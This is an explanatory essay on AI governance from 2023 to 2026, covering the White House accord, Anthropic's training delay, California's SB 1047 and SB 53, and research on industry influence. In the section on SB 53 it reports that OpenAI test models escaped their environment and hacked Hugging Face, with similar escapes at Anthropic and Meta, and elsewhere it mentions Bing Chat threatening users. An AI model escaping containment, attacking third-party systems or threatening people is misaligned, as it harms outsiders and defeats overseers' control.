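The Trump administration had favoured rapid development without guardrails, but in 2026 it began making its own voluntary arrangements with the labs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May under which the government would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August the White House met the leading companies to review a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. *White House won't publicly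 release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only the companies invited to take part would see the details. This meant nobody else could check whether a company had complied, a problem the audit of the 2023 commitments had already exposed.

On 29 September the President and the heads of six companies signed a public document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Under the accord, each company would set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls are effective, and form a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

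The auditor goes beyond what the companies had promised in 2023, and a board that has received a critical report will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But each company designs the controls its auditor will assess. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

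Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. The signers wrote that it might make sense to codify the steps in law over time. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

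### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

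Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the 14 days after training it. Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is much smaller than the six-week delay itself because Anthropic's other research continues, and much of what it learns in the meantime will improve the model when training begins. If developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about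 four.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The two estimates are not independent, and any model of how AI will speed up its own development involves a lot of guesswork. They measure only delay, so they leave out any benefit from Anthropic using the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

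Readers of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as routine. Investors were not alarmed, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's share price rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

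Anthropic's earlier promise to pause cannot explain this delay, because the company had withdrawn it nine months before. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice to hold itself to a higher standard. He has also written that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways that are hard to see from outside.

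### How the 2023 predictions fared

METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, and this largely happened. OpenAI published its framework, which included conditions for stopping, less than three months after METR's proposal. METR also expected criticism and experience to strengthen the policies. They became more detailed, and Anthropic added outside review, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all loosened the provisions that could have constrained them most.

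That result supports Campos's prediction that labs would not accept ambitious limits unless governments intervened. He had also warned that a commitment would become meaningless if it let responsible developers proceed whenever others were reckless. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause promise closely resemble that exception, and the company named competition as a cause, so this is the clearest case of competition leading a lab to drop a commitment.

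Christiano's prediction that a scaling policy would make a developer more likely to pause remains unproven. The ASL-3 safeguards show that a written threshold can change what a company does when the burden is moderate and the company can still sell the product. Nobody has yet seen a company reach a threshold it had published, find its safeguards unready, and stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI's pause followed embarrassing incidents, and Anthropic chose the date and length of its delay. In both cases, outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was acting out of sincere concern for safety or concern about its reputation or possible new laws.

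Hubinger expected governments to build on the companies' policies, and the defenders' best result is that they did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers in all three places had therefore drawn on policies like Anthropic's before Anthropic rewrote its own and withdrew its pause promise. How far those laws constrain a developer depends on whether they set any limits of their own or only hold each company to the limits it currently publishes.

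## Strong bills that fail and weaker bills that pass: California, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies that they write themselves. The two bills are the closest thing to a test of the feasibility argument, because they had the same author, legislature and governor.

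### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

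Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, and could use it internally only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

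From 2026, every developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit. A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

A developer could not have met the standard of reasonable care just by following a weak protocol of its own. A court would have considered the protocol's quality, how it compared with rivals' protocols, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, but no single factor would have been conclusive.

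The attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could not have a financial interest in the companies, would have approved regulations on which models the law covered.

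SB 1047 changed a good deal through amendment, but not every change weakened it. The April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers from some duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. Amendments proposed in the summer removed the exemption and added audits from 2028, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final bill brought the audits forward to 2026.

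### Where the companies stood

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long, critical letters (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024). Meta warned that the bill could make the state unfavourable to AI development (ThePrint).

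Anthropic at first offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was halfway between its own proposal and the original bill, and that the new bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still objected to the duties on cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists these objections and names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator among the bill's opponents. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a later post on *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog close to the bill's supporters, called his endorsement the most exciting because nobody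 could dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Fortune (2024) reports that eight members of Congress urged a veto. All eight were California Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, which also asked for a veto, cited statements by both of them. Fortune also reports that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would harm the AI ecosystem, particularly smaller developers.

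### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks, and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

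When Newsom warned of a false sense of security, he was using the legitimation argument against a strong measure, though critics normally use it against weak ones. This objection is unlikely to have decided the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, has the same computing threshold and places most of its duties on an even smaller group of companies. His second objection is more consistent with signing SB 53, since that bill sets few standards of any kind. He also opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The burden on these companies seems to have mattered more to him than the gaps in coverage, though none of this shows that their lobbying persuaded him.

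Senator Scott Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from any American policymaker.

### How SB 53 got weaker

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a framework for frontier models. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and in July he expanded it to follow the group's advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

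In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a bill that already left out the central parts of SB 1047. The bill required companies to publish how they managed catastrophic risks but not to meet any particular standard. The committee proposed strengthening it with yearly audits, starting in 2030, to check whether companies followed their own protocols. The audits would carry out the experts' recommendation of outside assessment, and the delay would give an auditing industry time to develop.

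By September the audits had gone. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others include:

- a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- a rise in the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- the loss of the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers;
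- the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- confidential reports to the state, in place of published ones, on the risks of models that companies use internally;
- a ban on local rules for frontier models.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who could claim protection. Employees qualify only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem elsewhere in the company may not be protected.

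| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | The company's framework decides |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Describe any use of outside assessors |
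| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| Special oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None; the existing emergency services office receives reports |

SB 53 still gives a company's promises some legal force. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which was not possible under the White House or Seoul commitments. A developer also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But it can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could legally drop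 a promise to pause.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labour and civil society groups supported it. Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*. Two industry groups opposed it, and three more opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly passed it with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

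This sequence is better evidence of industry influence than most accusations of capture offer. An expert report set out what the public needed, legislators then moved the bill's text away from it, and an official document cites industry opposition as the reason. The sequence is weaker evidence against governance researchers, because the experts had asked for more outside assessment than the law contains, and legislators removed the additional requirements. The advocates' role was to keep supporting the bill after that change.

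### Amodei's account

In December 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record on these bills in a long post on X, replying to a critic who doubted the company would support strong rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026).

Amodei writes that Anthropic quickly concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that the large companies hated the bill far more than they hate ordinary legislation. Anthropic, which then had 500 people, was too small to count. Amodei is fairly sure that the original bill never had any chance of becoming law.

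He therefore looked for a compromise. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafted alternative structures for it, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition and, he thinks, almost succeeded. But they decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to weaken it further. He then called the governor to repeat the company's cautious support. He writes that one investor threatened him, mafia-style, to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

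More contentiously, Amodei has the impression that safety advocates unintentionally helped create a lasting coalition against AI regulation by pushing a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan cause on social media. He says this coalition shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026 and kept Anthropic mostly on the defensive. He also says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but that Wiener had to compromise to get at least one other large company to take a neutral position. He presents the law as a start that made it possible to push for stronger bills in other states.

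Amodei is an interested party, since his company falls under these laws and he was writing to rebut the charge that it works against strong laws. Some of the changes between the two bills match what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including more time to report incidents and narrower whistleblower protections. That doesn't mean Anthropic requested them again in 2025, and it publicly backed that year's bill while most of the industry did not.

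### The supporters' answer, and the record

Supporters of SB 1047 had already denied that it was too strong. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in their *Letter to CA state leadership*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that the bill created no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. In that respect it was milder than some of the tools that governance researchers and lab employees had jointly proposed in 2023. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz described it as "centrally a transparency bill". Supporters could argue that if companies opposed even a bare minimum, they objected to enforceable duties in general, and a more tactful campaign would not have helped.

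The votes only partly fit Amodei's account. Both houses passed SB 1047 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the companies' opposition did not stop the bill in the legislature. The outcome then depended on Newsom's signature, and on that point Amodei's forecast was right. But the veto may have had several causes, since Newsom had also heard from senior members of his own party and a famous scientist. Musk's endorsement also fits the account poorly. Either xAI was also too small to matter in 2024, or one developer's support was not enough.

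His account of SB 53 is harder to confirm. The committee's list shows that Wiener did compromise under pressure, but it names no large company that moved to neutrality. It still includes the industry groups as opponents, although the committee warned that some might not have had time to update their positions. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had also opposed the law.

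The claim about the coalition has the least support. The opponents of 2024 included a Democratic governor and prominent Democratic members of Congress, so the dispute had not yet split along party lines. Companies and investors with billions of dollars at stake also had reason to organise against regulation whatever the advocates did. Industry groups still opposed the milder SB 53, and less than three months after it became law, Donald Trump signed an order meant to deter states from enforcing AI laws. The fight over SB 1047 may still have taught opponents how to work together. Evidence that it did would ideally come from the opponents themselves, such as statements from donors that they began giving because of the bill.

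The coalition did not always win. In July 2025 it failed to get a federal moratorium on state AI laws through the Senate, against opposition from groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). Polls are a poor guide here, because supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each commissioned polls that described the bill in their own terms.

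### The choice in numbers

Suppose advocates have to choose which of two bills to push. The numbers here are illustrative. The strict bill is worth 10 units of safety and passes with probability 0.05, roughly in line with Amodei's view of the original SB 1047. The weak bill is worth 3 units and passes with probability 0.6. If neither passes, a strict law follows some years later with probability 0.3.

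Pushing the strict bill is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.35.

Most of that value, 2.85 out of 3.35, comes from the second chance. Campaigning for a bill that will almost certainly fail can therefore be reasonable, as long as failure leaves the second chance open.

For the weak bill, let *q* be the probability that a strict law later replaces it once it has passed. Its passage is then worth 3 plus a chance *q* of gaining another 7. If it fails, the original later chance of 0.3 remains. Pushing the weak bill is worth

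0.6 × (3 + 7*q*) + 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 + 4.2*q*.

This is more than 3.35 whenever *q* is above about 0.08, so the weak bill could still be the better choice even if it cut the chance of a later strict law from 0.3 to 0.1, which would be severe displacement.

If the weak bill is worth only 1, the calculation becomes 0.6 × (1 + 9*q*) + 1.2, or 1.8 + 5.4*q*, and the threshold rises to about 0.29. The weak bill is then worth pushing only if it raises the later chance or barely lowers it.

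| Chance of a later strict law once the weak bill has passed | Weak bill worth 3 | Weak bill worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 3.42 | 2.34 |
| 0.3 (no effect) | 4.26 | 3.42 |
| 0.5 | 5.10 | 4.50 |

Two people can therefore agree that the strict bill has one chance in 20 and still disagree about what to do. The decision also depends on how much the weak bill is worth, and on whether it would block a stronger law or make one easier to pass. Much of the dispute is about what is politically realistic, which doesn't settle either of these questions.

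The strict bill's chance of passing matters unless it is tiny. If the weak bill is worth 3 and has no effect on later law, the strict bill is the better choice if its chance exceeds 18%. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, and nobody can say with confidence whether its chance at that point was 5% or 30%.

The model also assumes that a failed campaign has no lasting effect. If Amodei is right about a backlash, defeat might reduce the later chance from 0.3 to 0.2, which would lower the value of pushing the strict bill to 2.4. But defeat can also help. Newsom convened his experts because he had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 grew out of their report, so the weaker bill might not have existed without the stricter one.

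Another simplification favours waiting for a strict law. The model gives a strict law that arrives in five years the same weight as one that arrives now, which is wrong if the most dangerous AI models appear in between.

### How much SB 53 turned out to be worth

In late July 2026, during SB 53's first year, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and that none of these events triggered the law. OpenAI made its incident public voluntarily.

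The gap came partly from the late amendments. The July 2025 draft required reports of a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money. The final law counts only a loss of control that causes death or injury, so the website hack did not qualify. SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. It required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, or when important controls failed, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not increase that risk, but it would have had to defend that position to the attorney general.

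This evidence suggests that SB 53 is closer to the weak bill worth 1 than to the one worth 3, but the escapes tested only its reporting rules. A fine for breaking a published framework might still deter a company from ignoring its own safeguards, and outsiders would see no sign of it if it did.

### What followed in other states

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which imposed safety duties on frontier developers, but Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with language that Axios called "nearly verbatim" SB 53. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, from the newsletter itbb, traces the change and reports that Leading the Future, the industry's political fund, ran attack ads against one of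 the bill's sponsors. New York ultimately dropped the mandatory safety duties but kept some provisions tougher than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $3 million.

This is the best evidence for displacement in the American record. California's weak law, SB 53, gave Hochul a respectable alternative to a strong bill that New York's legislators had already approved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she might have vetoed the bill or demanded other cuts even without SB 53. But without a model to copy, she would have had to write the weaker version herself and defend it as her own.

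Illinois is a counterexample. It later enacted SB 315, which Amodei calls the strongest such law in the country, and he says Anthropic played a key part in getting it passed. He also says SB 53 allowed the company to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, which goes well beyond SB 53, and beyond the yearly audits in SB 1047. The proposal has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

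So the weak law did not prevent stronger ones everywhere. It is less clear whether it helped. Illinois acted after California's law and another year of rapid progress in AI, and either could have influenced its legislators. The list of five states shows only where companies have campaigned for bills, and those bills may still fail or be weakened, as SB 53 was.

The escapes of July 2026 led to the first request from a major lab to strengthen SB 53. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Defenders of the incremental approach can fairly point out that amending an existing statute is easier than passing a new one, but the pressure to amend this one came from an incident it had failed to cover. OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of a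 serious incident, limited to conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the hack OpenAI had already disclosed but would exclude an escape that did other kinds of damage.

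## Studies of industry influence on AI policy research, 2024 to 2026

An official list of amendments shows how industry opposition weakened SB 53. Companies' influence on the experts who advise lawmakers is harder to trace. Starting in 2024, researchers looked for it in interviews, news reports, publication records and comments to regulators.

### What policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The counts for the six most common answers appear in the paper and its abstract.

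| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, or promote their own standards and priorities | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from the prestige of their executives and engineers | 7 |
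| Media capture | Influence journalists | 7 |

Some experts worried that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. This worry is close to the legitimation charge. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

As examples of academic capture, the experts described companies funding research centres and academics needing the companies' computing power to study large models. A company can also promote researchers who already agree with it, for instance by endowing a professorship, without changing anyone's mind. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small circle of corporate critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. The experts thought that think tanks could be open to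 similar influence, but the paper describes no think tank that changed a recommendation.

Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying is private, and a former congressional staffer knows things that no database records. People in 15 interviews considered agenda-setting important, but this doesn't show that it works better than lobbying or that it changed any particular policy. The experts also chose from a list the interviewer gave them. Wei and colleagues found them through directories, searches and referrals rather than by random sampling, and the labs had no chance to give their own account.

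Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, but many were concerned about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that companies would get weak regulation or none.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and found 249 instances. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. This low initial agreement suggests that applying the categories depends heavily on the reader's judgement.

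The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The list also includes companies that disregard copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but not regulatory capture. Birhane and colleagues did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

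### What companies study and what they leave out

Companies can also influence a field through the questions they choose to research. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

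The companies' safety research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. To find gaps, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in actual use, including medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with the universities' 53, and 6 on behavioural problems such as persuasion and flattery, compared with 16. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots.

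Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publicise harms that could bring lawsuits or put off customers. That is plausible, but the universities did only slightly better, with 6% of their papers matching the keyword search. Safety and reliability also made up a larger share of the companies' research (16%) than of the universities' (12%). Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to a concern with existential risk that spread from the companies to universities, so researchers' convictions may explain some of what looks like commercial pressure. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words and research that companies don't publish.

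Most of this research is technical, so the figures reveal little about what think tanks recommend and more about the evidence they can use. The companies hold detailed records of how people use their models, and a policy researcher who wants rules for companion chatbots, for example, may have little to cite beyond what the companies publish. Company papers are also cited more, an average of 78 times against 22 for university papers. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for both sides.

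### What companies tell regulators in public

If companies use their knowledge to dominate regulators, some of that knowledge should appear in the comments they submit on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 federal dockets on AI, which are public files for proposed rules and requests for information. In each case the agency had later responded, for instance with guidance or a report. After removing comments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

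Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times that rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, perhaps because companies leave the legal arguments to them.

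More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once. Thirty-eight of the 779 made 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so heavy self-citation was not limited to industry.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. The interviews by Wei and colleagues also offer little support, since only one expert said companies might be overwhelming officials with material. But citations are a rough measure of information. An engineer can explain how a model fails without citing anything, and an agency may learn more from that than from 20 articles. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out part of Wagner's theory, the advantage of companies that can afford to write long comments.

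Companies have other ways to reach officials, such as the informal contacts that Wagner and colleagues counted at the EPA. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed policy, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

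### The dispute over evidence

Tran and colleagues think the businesses' limited citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such calls can make evidence harder to get.

Their argument starts with companies' control over the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on a new kind of accident until it happens. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect risks that companies conceal, that researchers struggle to measure, or that have no precedent.

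Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models would be a substantive rule, while a duty to register models or report incidents would be a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use released models. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute.

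They also suspect that some calls for evidence serve industry, as in the tobacco and climate debates, when companies promoted biased science and then cited the resulting doubt as a reason to wait. Their AI example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

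Readers should have known about those interests, but the omission does not show that the interests produced the argument. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, also opposed SB 1047, which fits the suspicion that they did. But she then co-led the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which recommended more outside assessment than the legislature was willing to require.

Not everyone who wants evidence first wants delay. The 17 authors apply their high standard of evidence to "highly committal" policy, and also call for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues reply that the article gives regulators no particular role in any of this, and that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them.

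The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. These are good reasons to hesitate over a ban, which could do great damage if the danger does not exist, but weaker reasons to oppose incident reports, which impose a comparatively small burden either way.

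But process rules can also be criticized as accommodating the labs. Casper and colleagues defend them as a light burden, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the most demanding ones. They respond to this criticism by arguing that a document changes a company's incentives once outsiders can use it. If a court can compare one developer's risk assessment with its rivals', carelessness can cost that developer money. SB 1047 provided for such comparisons, but SB 53 has no general duty of care, so courts have much less occasion to make them under it.

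### Too many researchers and too few advocates

In a series of posts in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued that the field did too much research and too little advocacy. He counted about three governance researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the United States. As a result, he argued, researchers were producing policies that nobody promoted to lawmakers. If he is right, the field could write demanding proposals, free of any lab's influence, and still fail to constrain the labs.

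Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

Green-Lowe's ratio does not show what the right balance between researchers and advocates would be. The two jobs also overlap, since a researcher who briefs a committee or helps draft a bill is doing part of an advocate's work. Advocates need workable proposals to promote, and more advocacy can backfire, as Amodei believes it did over SB 1047. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the conclusion, because his group depended on donations for advocacy. His count predates the rise of political funds that favour AI safety.

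### The charge that safety rules protect the largest companies

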